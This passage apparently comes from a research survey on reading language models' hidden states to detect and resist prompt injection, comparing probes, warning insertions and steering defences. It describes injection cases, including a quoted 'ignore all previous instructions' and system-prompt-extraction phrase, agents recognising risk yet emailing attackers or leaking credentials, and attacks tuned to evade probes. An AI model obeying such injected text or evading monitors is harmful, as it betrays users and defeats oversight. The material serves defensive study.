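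In one experiment, Hauke and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B summarise the main pathologies in 50 hospital discharge letters. They hid a fake style guide in the middle of each letter, telling the model to write a short, reassuring paragraph and never to list diagnoses, abnormal results or medications. They then put the hidden state at every token of the model's answer into words and gave these descriptions to another language model, which judged them without seeing the letter or the injection.

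The judge detected the injection in 49 of 50 cases when it read the verbalised states, and in two when it read the answers alone. On clean letters, it raised one false alarm from the states and none from the answers.

The comparison puts the answers at a disadvantage, because the judge could not check them against the letters. In one case, the clean summary named a kidney tumour, while the manipulated one offered only general reassurance. A doctor who had the letter could notice the omission. The result shows that someone who cannot check the letters would learn more from the verbalised states than from the answers, but it does not show that the answers would deceive every reader.

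The published example doesn't show that Gemma recognised an attack. The verbaliser described "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout", which is what the style guide made the model produce. A legitimate guide of the same kind might lead to the same description. The judge's instructions listed reassurance and omission among the signs of an injection, so the judge could detect the attack from its effects without any indication that Gemma considered the guide suspicious.

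The experiment lacks the control that would separate these possibilities, which is to put the same style guide in the system prompt. A hospital might do this to get reassuring summaries for patients. If the judge flagged those summaries just as often, it would be detecting the reassuring style rather than recognition of an attack.

The results for a different attack also suggest that the signal reflects the injection's effects. The model had to recommend a treatment for high blood pressure, and the injection told it to prefer two drugs, one of them nifedipine. In one version, the injected text imitated the control tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Gemma recommended nifedipine in all 50 cases, but the judge detected the injection from the verbalised states in only seven. On Llama-3.3-70B, the judge flagged six of 50, the same number as for clean letters. Recommending an ordinary drug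 leaves fewer unusual traces than suppressing every diagnosis. If the models had silently identified the forged directive as an attack, the verbalised states could have revealed it in these cases too.

When the same drug preference came in a planted prescribing note, the judge detected it from the verbalised states in 39 of 50 cases. But Gemma cited the note as a reason for its choice in 30 of the 50 answers, so at least in those it evidently treated the attacker's text as a legitimate authority.

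The verbaliser may also add its own knowledge to what was in the hidden state. Its false-alarm rate on clean letters is low, so it is unlikely to report nonexistent attacks regularly, but it could still add details to a real trace.

Hauke and colleagues found something closer to recognition when users made openly unsafe medical requests, such as a request to fabricate trial data. This time they also verbalised the hidden states while Gemma was reading the request. A safety concern appeared in the descriptions for 11 of the 14 requests that Gemma later refused, none of the 20 harmless ones, and all six unsafe requests that it fulfilled. The presence of a concern therefore did not determine whether Gemma refused.

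These descriptions are about the request, not the style of an answer, though they might partly reflect the request's alarming content. A comparable test for prompt injection would verbalise the states at the hidden style guide's tokens. If the descriptions identified the guide as unauthorised when it was planted in a letter, but not when the hospital had supplied the same words, that would be good evidence that the model had recognised the attack.

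## Whether the signal predicts resistance to the attack

Even if the email assistant's hidden states identified the supplier's line as an attack, the assistant could still forward the sales figures. Across many attacks, the internal signal might be stronger when the model resists, as expected if the model acts on a warning. It might be stronger when the model obeys, which would suggest that the signal reflects the attacker's influence. Or it might be unrelated to the outcome and indicate only that an instruction is present.

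Clean texts can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities, because they contain no attack that could succeed or fail. The test requires prompts that all contain an injection, a signal measured before the model answers, and a judgement of whether the model followed each injection. The AUROC for ranking successful attacks above failed ones is above 0.5 if the signal tends to be stronger when the model follows the injection, and below 0.5 if it tends to be stronger when the model resists.

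Showing no relation between the signal and resistance takes more data, because a small sample may miss a difference. On GLM-5.2, for example, only 0.4% of the injections in AgentDojo succeeded, so 100 runs with an injection would probably include no successes. The attacks also need to be comparable. If some are crude and others subtle, the signal may vary with the style of the attack, which may separately affect whether the model obeys.

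### Five detectors on the same prompts

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Sarthak Gupta and Priyanka Tembey of the security vendor Operant AI compared five detectors from other research groups by outcome. They used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 attacks for each and the same 1,000 benign texts for both. Every prompt consisted of a trusted task, such as summarising a support ticket, followed by external content. The models answered once, without tools or written reasoning, and always chose the most likely next token so that the same prompt would give the same answer.

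The language model GPT-5.6-luna judged each answer twice with different instructions, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the answer visibly did what the attacker wanted. Quoting, translating or warning about the injection didn't count. Qwen followed 800 of its 2,000 attacks and Gemma followed 569. Gupta and Tembey fixed all the detector scores before adding the outcomes, so the outcomes could not influence the choice of layers or attention heads.

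| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian-lens probe | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Each figure is the AUROC for separating one group of attacks from the benign texts. Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe separated successful attacks better than failed ones on both models, while PIShield and the lens probe separated failed attacks better. The differences in AUROC range from 0.046 for the role probe on Gemma to 0.269 for the lens probe on Gemma, and all ten are larger than their margins of error.

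These figures don't directly measure how well a detector tells a successful attack from a failed one. Suppose a detector scores two benign texts at 0.2 and 0.6, two successful attacks at 0.65 and 0.7, and two failed attacks at 0.5 and 0.9. It separates the successful attacks from the benign texts with an AUROC of 1.0, and the failed attacks from the benign texts with an AUROC of 0.75. But both successful attacks score above one failed attack and below the other, so the AUROC for ranking successes above failures is 0.5.

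Gupta and Tembey provide more direct evidence by reporting average scores for some detectors, which differ between successful and failed attacks. On Qwen, Attention Tracker averaged 0.808 on successful attacks and 0.475 on failed ones, while PIShield averaged 0.594 on successful attacks and 0.856 on failed ones. On Gemma, Attention Tracker averaged 0.771 on successful attacks and 0.522 on failed ones, and the exposure probe averaged 0.528 and 0.353.

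### Blunt attacks and subtle ones

Gupta and Tembey explain the pattern by what each detector measures. PIShield detects injections, and the lens probe detects concepts related to attacks. Both signals should be strongest when the injection is explicit, which also makes it easier for the model to reject. Attention Tracker measures how far the last token's attention has moved from the user's task to the external text. A model needs information from that text to follow an injected instruction, so this score is more closely related to the attacker's influence on the answer. The role probe measures whether the text resembles a privileged speaker, and the exposure probe uses the model's state just before it answers.

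Two attacks on Qwen illustrate the difference. The first, placed after some meeting notes, told Qwen to ignore all previous instructions, enter "unrestricted expert mode" and reveal the system prompt. Qwen declined and offered to summarise the meeting. The second, an internal note in a support ticket about travel expenses, asked for administrator addresses and default account names instead of a summary. Qwen supplied plausible addresses and passwords.

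PIShield's result might mean that recognising an attack helps a model resist it, or the attack's wording could affect both the score and the outcome. Suppose 100 blunt attacks all score 0.9 and 10 succeed, while 100 subtle ones all score 0.5 and 60 succeed. Failed attacks would average 0.78 and successful ones 0.56, even though the score doesn't predict the outcome within either group. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare attacks with similar wording, or change the signal inside the model while leaving the text alone.

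The lens probe also takes some of its inputs from the first 20 tokens of the model's answer, when a refusal may already have begun. Gemma began one answer to a failed attack by saying that the user was using jailbreak techniques. A lens that detects attack-related words will score that sentence highly, so part of the probe's advantage on failed attacks may come from the resistance itself.

Gupta and Tembey's attack set could also favour some detectors. They replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with strengthened versions that succeeded, adding a directive to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. On Gemma, these versions make up 41% of the successful attacks and none of the failed ones, so a detector that responds to the directive would separate successful attacks better for that reason alone. On Qwen, they make up only about 7% of the successful attacks,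 yet Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks is just as large, so the directive can't explain the whole pattern.

The study tests adapted versions of the original methods. PIShield originally receives only the external data, but here it also received the user's task. The role probe measured resemblance to the system prompt, while Ye and colleagues had linked the success of injections to resemblance to the user. Gupta and Tembey trained the exposure probe on AgentDojo runs and then applied it to single prompts without tools. The results are therefore a poor guide to which original method is best, but they clearly show that detectors with similar overall scores can respond to different attacks.

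### Separate probes for presence and success

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, made the comparison within attacks that the table lacks. They trained one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it, using only attacks to train the second. Both probes use the last token's attention before the model answers. For each attention head, they calculate

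ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

where S_ins is the attention on the developer's instruction and S_data is the attention on the data. A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction and 0.1 to the data has ρ = 0.75. Each probe is a logistic regression on these ratios, with a penalty that removes most heads from the calculation.

The experiments covered six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four tasks (sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension). The presence probe separated attacked from clean inputs perfectly on every model, with an AUROC of 1.000. When Qin and colleagues used the same score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC fell to 0.707. The success probe predicted this with an average AUROC of 0.953, ranging from 0.919 for translation to 0.982 for sentiment classification.

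The 0.707 means that higher presence scores went with obedience in this study, whereas PIShield gave higher scores to attacks that failed. The presence probe of Qin and colleagues is based on attention, which may explain why its scores relate to the outcome in the same direction as Attention Tracker's did in the other study.

On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically used about ten heads and the success probe 100 to 300. For summarisation on Mistral-Nemo, the presence probe used seven heads, mostly in early layers, while the success probe used 149, mainly in middle and deep layers. Qin and colleagues conclude that detecting an injection and being hijacked by it are distinct internal phenomena. The difference in head counts is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they penalised the presence probe much more strongly. Still, a few heads were enough to detect an injection in this data.

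The success probe may predict success simply by detecting which version of the developer's prompt was used. There were six versions, from a plain instruction to one with an explicit safety warning and a repeated statement of the task. The version affects how much attention the instruction receives, and the two strongest versions reduced the attack success rate by 30 to 70 percentage points in most cases.

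With the plainest prompt for sentiment classification, Qwen3-8B followed 178 of 500 attacks and resisted 322. The two probes together flagged about 170 of the successful attacks and only 12.4% of the failed ones. The version of the prompt was the same throughout, so in this test the success probe must have used something other than the version. It might still have learned which styles of attack usually work, since the test mixed several.

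Attention Tracker flagged every failed attack in the same experiment, with all six versions of the prompt, but in Gupta and Tembey's comparison it separated failed attacks from benign texts rather poorly. The two experiments used different attacks and tasks, and the first counted alarms at a fixed threshold while the second measured AUROC. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to treat lost attention to the user's task as a general sign that an attack will succeed. On short, simple prompts, an injection may attract attention whether or not the model follows it.

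An attacker can also weaken the connection between the model's attention and the attack's success. Qin and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that would hijack Qwen3-8B while lowering the success probe's score. Of 50 such attacks, 45 succeeded, and 12 of those went undetected. A model can evidently follow an injection without showing the attention pattern that the probe learned from ordinary attacks.

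### Predicting success during an agent's run

An attack's outcome is harder to predict when the target is an agent, because the agent may take several more steps after it reads the injection. On Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues' probes trained to predict attack success scored 0.825 to 0.891, well below the scores of their exposure probes.

The figures for success include some easy cases. An injection can't succeed in a run where the agent never reads it, and that was the case in 26,802 of the 61,260 Qwen3-8B runs. The attack succeeded in 24.1% of the others, or about 8,300 runs. A detector that knew only whether the agent had read the injection, and nothing about its reaction, would flag every success and about 49% of the remaining runs. Its AUROC would be

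(1 + 1 − 0.49) / 2 ≈ 0.75

This comparison is rough because the calculation counts whole runs, whereas the probes scored individual moments. But it shows that much of a score of 0.825 could come from exposure to an injection. Testing the success probe only on moments just after the agent had read an injection would show how well it predicts the agent's reaction.

The probes may also have used the application as a shortcut. Dong and colleagues trained them on Slack, where 63.4% of the injections that reached Qwen3-8B succeeded, and workspace, where only 1.0% did. A probe that could tell the two applications apart would therefore be able to predict much of the difference in success in the training data. That wouldn't help on the strict test, which uses banking and travel, but it could raise scores on test sets that include Slack and workspace.

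Randomness in the agents' responses also limits how accurate such a prediction can be. Dong and colleagues sampled the agents' words with some randomness, so the same prompt could lead to obedience in one run and resistance in another, even though the hidden state before the response was identical. Suppose half of all prompts lead to a successful attack 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Even a probe that output these probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.8. Some of the gap between predicting exposure and predicting success may therefore come from this randomness rather than from information missing in the hidden states. Gupta and Tembey avoided this limit because their models always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

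### The knowledge-action gap

If a strong exposure signal protected a model, successful attacks should produce weak signals. To find successful attacks, Dong and colleagues had another language model rewrite injected tool results until the agent obeyed. In one rewrite, the landlord's notice listed two required actions, changing the account password and raising the standing order, as if both came from the landlord. They kept 500 successful runs each for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. The original exposure probes detected the injected tool results in these runs with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992, respectively.

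No attack failed in these runs, so they can't show whether the signal is stronger or weaker when the model resists. They are still clear examples of the knowledge-action gap.

To find out where resistance breaks down, Dong and colleagues examined the 634 flagged turns on Qwen3-8B described earlier. They took the turns from 852 runs of the hardest banking and travel settings, so the results don't describe attacks in general. GPT-5.4 sorted the turns into three groups:

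| What the agent did in that turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not discuss the risk in its reasoning | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk but took a non-defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Judged the content defensively and took a safe action | 140 | 22.1% |

In the largest group of turns, the agent recognised the risk in its own reasoning but still did, prepared or advanced the attacker's task, or at least didn't defend against it effectively. An agent that simply mistakes the attacker's words for the user's would be unlikely to recognise the risk, so role confusion alone is a poor explanation for these turns. It remains a good candidate for the turns in which the agent didn't discuss the risk.

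The 47.0% depends on how GPT-5.4 interpreted "recognition". Reasoning that mentioned only a conflict with the original task did not belong in the first group, so some turns in the second group may involve something weaker than identifying an attack. GPT-5.4 was also given only the agent's reasoning and action in that turn, without the user's request or the tool result. If the agent made a payment without explaining why in its reasoning, nothing in that input showed whether the user or the attacker had asked for it.

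As a predictor that the attack would eventually fail, a turn in the third group had a precision of 92.9% and a recall of 47.8%. If each turn counts once, this means the attack failed after 130 of the 140 defensive turns and 142 of the other 494 (about 29%). Explicit defence is therefore a fairly reliable sign that the attack will fail, but more than half of the turns that preceded a failed attack showed no such defence. In those cases, a later decision or a mistake by the agent may have stopped the attack.

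The 92.9% doesn't reflect defensive reasoning alone, because the third group also required a safe action. An agent that has just declined to take a step towards the attacker's goal is more likely to end the run safely, regardless of its reasoning. A better test would predict the outcome from the reasoning alone and compare turns in which the agent took the same action. The figure also comes from text that the agent wrote, so it doesn't show that a probe could detect an equally reliable sign before the agent began to reason.

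### Resistant models and their explanations

The Mind-Reader QA results also differ between resistant and vulnerable models. The top-ranked statements for Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 were about the injection's influence on the model's plan. These three models also had the lowest attack success rates, averaging 1.6%, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Dong and colleagues suggest that a signal tied to the next action may be more useful to a model than one that registers only the injection's presence.

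If three of eight models received this kind of explanation at random, the chance that they would be the three most resistant ones is 1 in 56. That would be modest evidence if the researchers had predicted the pattern, but it is weaker because they ranked 128 statements for each model and could have noticed many other patterns.

The three resistant models are also the three largest and the three most recent of the eight. Their resistance might come from better training against injections, and that training might also change how they answer questions about their plans. Four of the other five models belong to the Qwen family, so the comparison is partly between Qwen models and models from other developers.

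The boundary between the groups is also less clear than the averages suggest. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on Gemma-4-31B and 3.0% on Qwen3.5-2B, which is in the other group. The small Qwen model completed only 55.1% of its users' tasks in the runs with injections, compared with 91.7% for Gemma, so it may often have failed at the attacker's tasks because it wasn't capable of doing them.

A correlation across eight models can suggest that a signal about planning helps a model resist attacks, but it can't show that it does. It also doesn't show whether the signal is stronger in the attacks that a model resists. Researchers could test whether the signal helps by following one model through safety training and checking if the explanation changes before the model's resistance improves.

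### Decoding what the model is about to do

Other studies label hidden states by what the model does rather than what it has read. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, uses linear probes at each layer to distinguish a model that carries out its original task from one that carries out an injected instruction. The paper reports that this signal generalises across models, attack templates and payloads. If the model has faced a choice between the two tasks, an injection is present whichever it carries out, so a probe that only detects the injection's presence couldn't distinguish the two cases.

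A probe that reads the hidden state before the model starts answering can predict which task the model will carry out. Once the model has begun to write, the state also contains the start of the chosen task, so the probe may only be recognising what the model is already doing.

Hidden states predict an attack's success most clearly for prompt leakage, in which an attacker tries to make a model reveal its hidden system prompt. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected answers to many such attacks and labelled them by whether the model revealed the prompt, including leaks that weren't word for word. Linear probes on hidden states from before the answer predicted leakage with an AUROC of at least 0.90 on every model tested, even with new system prompts and new attacks. Because the result held for new attacks, it is less likely that the probes had memorised which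 wordings tend to work.

The probe can't show that a model has "decided" to leak, the word used in the title, because the score would also be high if the prompt only made leakage very likely. Leakage is also simpler than most attacks on agents, because the model can do it in a single answer, using text already in its context.

*The Model's Tell* (2026) goes beyond prediction by changing the hidden state. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half of the protected text. It averaged the last token's hidden state over successful attacks and over failed ones, and took the difference:

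d = average state before leaking − average state before not leaking

Adding a multiple of d to the hidden state generally made the model reveal more of the protected text, and subtracting one made it reveal less. The score of a separately trained risk probe moved in the same direction.

Because the prompts stayed the same, their wording can't explain the change. The direction d therefore affects the outcome, at least for this model and type of attack. The researchers steered along d, not along the risk probe's own direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses the pattern the probe reads. And d might represent a tendency to comply or to repeat earlier text, rather than recognition.

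A clear internal sign of conflict also doesn't appear to guarantee that a model follows the right instruction when no attacker is involved. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied models whose system prompt and user gave conflicting instructions. The models often ignored the rule that the system prompt takes priority, but readily followed social cues such as an appeal to authority. Yet the internal sign of conflict was stronger in the cases involving the system prompt than in those involving social cues.

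### Presence, influence and resistance

The best evidence that a signal predicts the outcome comes from studies that compared attacks with other attacks. By that standard, the strongest predictors are Qin and colleagues' success probe and the leakage probes, both trained on what the model did. Ye and colleagues' Userness score also qualifies, although they tested it on only one model and one kind of theft. All of these measure something that makes the model more likely to obey the attacker, such as how much attention it gives the attacker's text or how closely that text resembles the user's words.

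PIShield and TaskTracker are better understood as detecting whether an injection is present than whether it influences the model. PIShield's scores were higher for failed attacks, though this may be because those attacks were blunter, and TaskTracker's distances were about the same whether attacks succeeded or failed. The exposure probe also mainly detects presence, although it separated successful attacks somewhat better in Gupta and Tembey's comparison. Attention Tracker might detect influence, but the results conflict.

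A presence detector can still be useful against successful attacks, as Kale and Vishwanath's repaired probe was in familiar applications. The distinction between an attack's presence and its success matters more when the response to an alarm disrupts useful work. A company that blocks every email containing an injection also loses the summaries its assistant would have written correctly.

None of these experiments has isolated a recognition signal that makes a model more likely to resist the same attack. The steering results for prompt leakage show that researchers can test for such an effect. With an email assistant, they could strengthen a recognition signal, leave the supplier's message unchanged, and measure whether the assistant forwards the sales figures less often.

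## Using the signal to make models resist

If a model encodes an injection but doesn't act on that information, a system built around the model can. Dong and colleagues built such a system and measured whether the agent then resisted. Other researchers changed the hidden states, which is a more direct test because the text stays the same and no outside system triggers a warning.

### A warning in the agent's own reasoning

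Dong and colleagues call their defence AGRI, short for Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention. Before each response, the exposure probe scores the agent's hidden state. If the score is above 0.5, AGRI writes the first few sentences of the agent's private reasoning, and the agent continues from there. These first-person sentences remind the agent that it has just seen untrusted tool content that may contain an injected task, and that it must not carry out any such task. They also commit it to identifying the user's original request and taking only facts from the tool result. The intervention stays on for the next three turns, in case the attack takes effect later.

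Dong and colleagues tested AGRI on six models, using eight of the hardest banking and travel settings in AgentDojo. The probe's training data came from neither application. They ran 3,408 attack trials for each combination of model and defence, and used 291 clean runs across all four applications to measure any loss in task performance. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of clean tasks the agent completed, both in percent.

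| Model | No defence | Tool reminder | Warning on every turn | AGRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 65.6 | 18.2 / 68.0 | 3.6 / 54.3 | 2.9 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 / 50.7 | 8.5 / 47.9 | 2.3 / 29.2 | 3.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 / 93.8 | 7.6 / 90.7 | 2.7 / 82.6 | 3.0 / 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 92.4 | 0.1 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 89.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0 / 70.6 | 15.0 / 66.3 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 7.0 / 66.8 |
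| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 / 91.4 | 0.0 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 91.1 | 0.0 / 91.8 |

The tool reminder is a safety note at the end of every tool result. The every-turn warning inserts the same sentences as AGRI but doesn't use a probe.

### What the probe adds

The warning blocks about as many attacks without the probe as with it, so the drop in attack success comes from the text of the warning. The probe mainly preserves the agent's usefulness. On Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 69.1% of clean tasks with AGRI and 54.3% with a warning on every turn. With 291 runs, these percentages each have a margin of error of roughly three to six points. The small apparent gain over no defence could therefore be chance, but the gap between the two versions of the warning is too large for that. On Gemma-4-31B, the constant warning barely reduced clean-task completion, so the probe had little room to help.

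Simpler measures are sometimes enough. With the tool reminder, which needs no access to hidden states, only 0.1% of attacks on Qwen3.5-27B succeeded, at about the same cost as AGRI. AGRI clearly outperforms the reminder on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-oss-20B.

The content of the inserted reasoning also matters. With SAFEPATH, an existing method that starts every turn with a general thought about safety, 42.5% of attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded. With a specific instruction against injections in the system prompt, 38.8% succeeded. A specific warning inside the model's reasoning worked far better than either, although it differed from the system prompt instruction in wording as well as position.

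Dong and colleagues see AGRI as bridging the knowledge-action gap. The results show that these models can resist most of the attacks when warned at the right moment, but not that a model uses the exposure signal on its own initiative, because the probe, the threshold and the warning are all outside the model, like the switch for SafeSwitch's refusal head. A text classifier could trigger the same warning. Comparing the two triggers at the same alarm rate would show whether reading hidden states has any advantage here.

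AGRI also doesn't settle why the undefended models obey injected instructions. A warning could help a model that had detected the threat and obeyed anyway, but it could equally help one that had mistaken the attacker's words for the user's, because it identifies the text's source. It may also work because models tend to accept conclusions that appear in their own reasoning, as they did with the forged reasoning of Ye and colleagues.

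Sometimes the warning changes the agent's reasoning but not its action. Dong and colleagues ran AGRI on Qwen3-8B 4,260 times across five thresholds. In 108 of those runs, the warning appeared and the attack still succeeded. In one, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. After the warning, the agent reasoned only about restaurants and picked a suitable one, but then sent an email to the attacker's address.

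### Warnings on harmless turns

The completion rates for clean tasks measure false alarms only indirectly, because a model may still complete a task after an unnecessary warning. On Qwen3.5-9B, AGRI lowered the completion rate by 5.6 points and the constant warning lowered it by 11.2. If the drop is proportional to the number of runs with a warning, AGRI's probe raised an alarm in about half of the clean runs. The same calculation gives about a quarter for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-oss-20B. These estimates are very rough because the differences are close to the margin of error.

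The known false-alarm rates of such probes make these estimates plausible. For probes with the same recipe and the same threshold of 0.5, Kale and Vishwanath estimated that the median probe would flag almost a third of tool results in familiar applications, although only 1% contained attacks. Even if a probe flagged only 20% of harmless results, independently of one another, a clean run with three tool results would trigger at least one warning with a probability of

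1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Each alarm keeps the intervention on for three more turns, and the median run lasts only three or four, so one false alarm can affect most of a run. Matched negatives should reduce this problem but may lead to more missed attacks in new applications.

Even a correct alarm can interfere with the user's task. In the landlord's notice case, the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a file, but the warning forbids this. Dong and colleagues published one run in which the agent, after the warning, concluded that the user had only wanted it to read the file.

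Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, tested his own version of AGRI while evaluating a different defence at Microsoft. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded in 6.2% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 43% to 49% across undefended runs. But the agent completed only 78% as many clean tasks as it did undefended, compared with about 95% when calculated from Dong and colleagues' figures for the same model. Russinovich's version differs from the original in some details, so it is unclear what caused the discrepancy. On Qwen3-30B, attacks succeeded in 10% of cases and the agent completed no fewer clean tasks than it did undefended. He also found that the warning led agents to reread the same content, which made their prompts about ten times longer.

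### Steering against a hijack

A steering test needs to compare the chosen direction with random directions. It also needs to check that the agent still does its job, because an agent that does nothing would not follow an attacker's instructions either.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on AgentDojo with two kinds of direction. To find the first, the role direction, they gave models prompts in which the same command was either a request to carry out (instruction) or part of a note to summarise (data). They then subtracted the average hidden state for data from the average for instructions. A probe could tell the two roles apart with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the quotation marks around the command suggested the wrong role.

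They based the second direction on behaviour. They took the last token before the agent's next action and subtracted the average hidden state in runs where the agent resisted from the average in runs where the attacker had hijacked it. To steer along a direction d, they changed the hidden state h to

h′ = h − λ · max(0, d·h − m) · d

Here d·h is the reading along the direction, m is its average on benign prompts, and λ sets the strength. The edit applies only to readings above the benign average. If m is 1.0 and the reading is 1.5, an edit with λ = 1 would lower the reading to 1.0. Yu and colleagues used λ = 32, which would lower it to −14.5. At that strength, the edit removes the signal and also pushes the reading far below its normal range.

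The table gives attack success rates over 240 attacked runs per model in the Slack application.

| Edit | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Random direction | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Role direction | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Hijacked-minus-resisted direction | 21.2% | 19.5% |

Steering along the role direction had almost no effect. Yet on a separate set of Qwen runs, the reading along that direction at the same layer separated hijacked from resisted runs with an AUROC of 0.727. A signal can therefore predict whether an attack succeeds without being a useful place to intervene. (In simpler synthetic attacks, editing a later layer along the role direction did lower success, from 46% to 26%.)

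The direction based on behaviour reduced attack success by about 13 points on both models and changed the share of user tasks completed by just over two points at most. When Yu and colleagues tested a family of attacks they had left out of the training runs, about 70% to 75% of the reduction remained. The position of the edit also mattered. In a smaller set of Qwen runs, 84% of attacks succeeded without an edit, 31% with an edit at the last token before the action, and 83% with an edit at a random token. Directions fitted to one source of text, such as Slack or the agent's stored memory, did little to stop attacks from another source.

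This direction comes from what the agents did, so it may represent an action the agent is about to take. Nothing in the experiment links it to recognising an attack.

Yu and colleagues also report that the role direction controls which tool a model chooses, but their test doesn't isolate role. They paired a request for the weather with a request for a calculation and copied the hidden state's component along the role direction from one prompt to the other. In layers 18 to 22, this reversed 82% to 98% of the choices, while copying everything except that component reversed only 4% to 7%. Both prompts were genuine user requests with the same role, so the direction must also carry information about which tool the user needs. This makes it a poor measure of role in those layers.

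### Steering in both directions

Russinovich sets a stricter standard for his own defence, also called CounterSteer. He finds a direction by averaging the hidden states over the injected text, separately for attacks the model followed and attacks it resisted, and taking the difference. He accepts the direction only if subtracting it makes the model less likely to follow injections and adding it makes following them more likely, while the agent still calls tools normally.

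Four of five models passed both halves of the test. Adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. The fifth model, Gemma-4-31B, already followed every injection in the test, so only the reduction was measurable. Random directions of the same size never raised attack success. Because the prompt is identical in every condition, these results are stronger evidence than AGRI's that something inside the model affects obedience.

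CounterSteer defends against injection by subtracting a fixed amount of the direction from every token of every tool result, without using a probe to decide when to intervene. On 180 AgentDojo cases, 10% to 49% of attacks succeeded across the five models without the defence, and 0.6% to 7.9% succeeded with it. With the defence, the models completed 93% to 100% as many clean tasks as they did without it. On gpt-oss-20b, every attack that still succeeded was in a task where the user had told the agent to follow retrieved text, as with the landlord's notice. This fits Russinovich's interpretation that the direction marks text as an instruction to follow.

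Some attacks don't depend on this direction. An attacker may leave the agent's legitimate tool call in place and change only one value in it, such as an account number. Russinovich's probes could not predict from the injected text whether the model would adopt the false value (AUROC 0.53), but they could once the model was writing that value (AUROC 0.82 to 0.90). Steering at that point made no detectable difference. Four of 65 attacks succeeded with steering, compared with five without it.

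The experiments also tested role confusion by shifting the hidden states along the user-role direction. This changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b, the model that Ye and colleagues used for their agent attacks, but not on Qwen3-30B, although the direction based on behaviour did work there. Role confusion therefore seems to be part of the cause on gpt-oss-20b, but it isn't a general explanation.

Another direction, which Russinovich calls "prohibition", separated attacks cleanly in held-out data, but steering along it left attack success at about 30%. He concludes that the direction reflects the model's decision but doesn't cause it.

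None of these experiments shows that strengthening a model's recognition of an attack makes it resist. The directions that work reduce the influence of the injected text, which could happen without the model representing that text as a threat. *ARGUS* (2025), a defence for models that process images as well as text, steers the model using a probe's weights. But the probe learns to distinguish answers to the user's request from answers to the attacker's, so this steering also targets compliance rather than recognition of an attack.

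Research on harmful requests gives a reason not to expect much from steering along a probe's weights. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) steered three models along a probe's direction, and a standard jailbreak succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% without steering. The paper also tested a Qwen model whose safety training had worn off during later fine-tuning. Blocking that model's answers whenever a probe raised an alarm reduced jailbreak success from 50.0% to 4.2%. A probe can evidently work well as a trigger for an outside response even if its direction is of little use for steering.

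### Probes in commercial systems

Companies already use probes as triggers. Citing the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. They also cite work on Anthropic's safety classifiers and Google's Gemini models that uses probes to detect other risks. Placing a probe in front of a larger classifier reduced the cost of monitoring by more than a factor of ten.

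False alarms do less harm when a probe is used as a first filter than they do in AGRI, because a harmless email that triggers the probe only goes through a second check and the agent's reasoning doesn't change. The adoption of probes shows that they take little enough compute to be practical, but it doesn't show what they detect. A probe that responds partly to formatting can still be useful as a first filter if the second check is accurate.

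### Attackers who adapt

On attacks strengthened against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, the best exposure probes still had AUROCs of at least 0.956. But Dong and colleagues point out that neither of their two methods for strengthening attacks optimised them against the probe or AGRI. The result shows that an injection can become better at fooling the agent while remaining easy to detect, but not what would happen if the attacker also tried to evade detection. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers with access to a model's internals defeated such monitors.

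Attackers can still adapt to steering that doesn't use a probe, even though there is no detector to evade. Russinovich used an automated attacker that revised its injections in response to the defended agent. On gpt-oss-20b, the attacker succeeded about 67% of the time with no defence, 17.5% with CounterSteer and 14.3% with his version of AGRI. Yu and colleagues' edit didn't reduce the success of adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, which was 26.3% without the edit and 27.4% with it.

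Automated attackers may also be weaker than a large group of people. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition held with the 2025 SaTML conference, participants attacked a simulated email assistant protected by various defences. The competition produced a dataset of about 461,000 attacks, and Russinovich counts 2,018 distinct texts among them that succeeded from start to finish.
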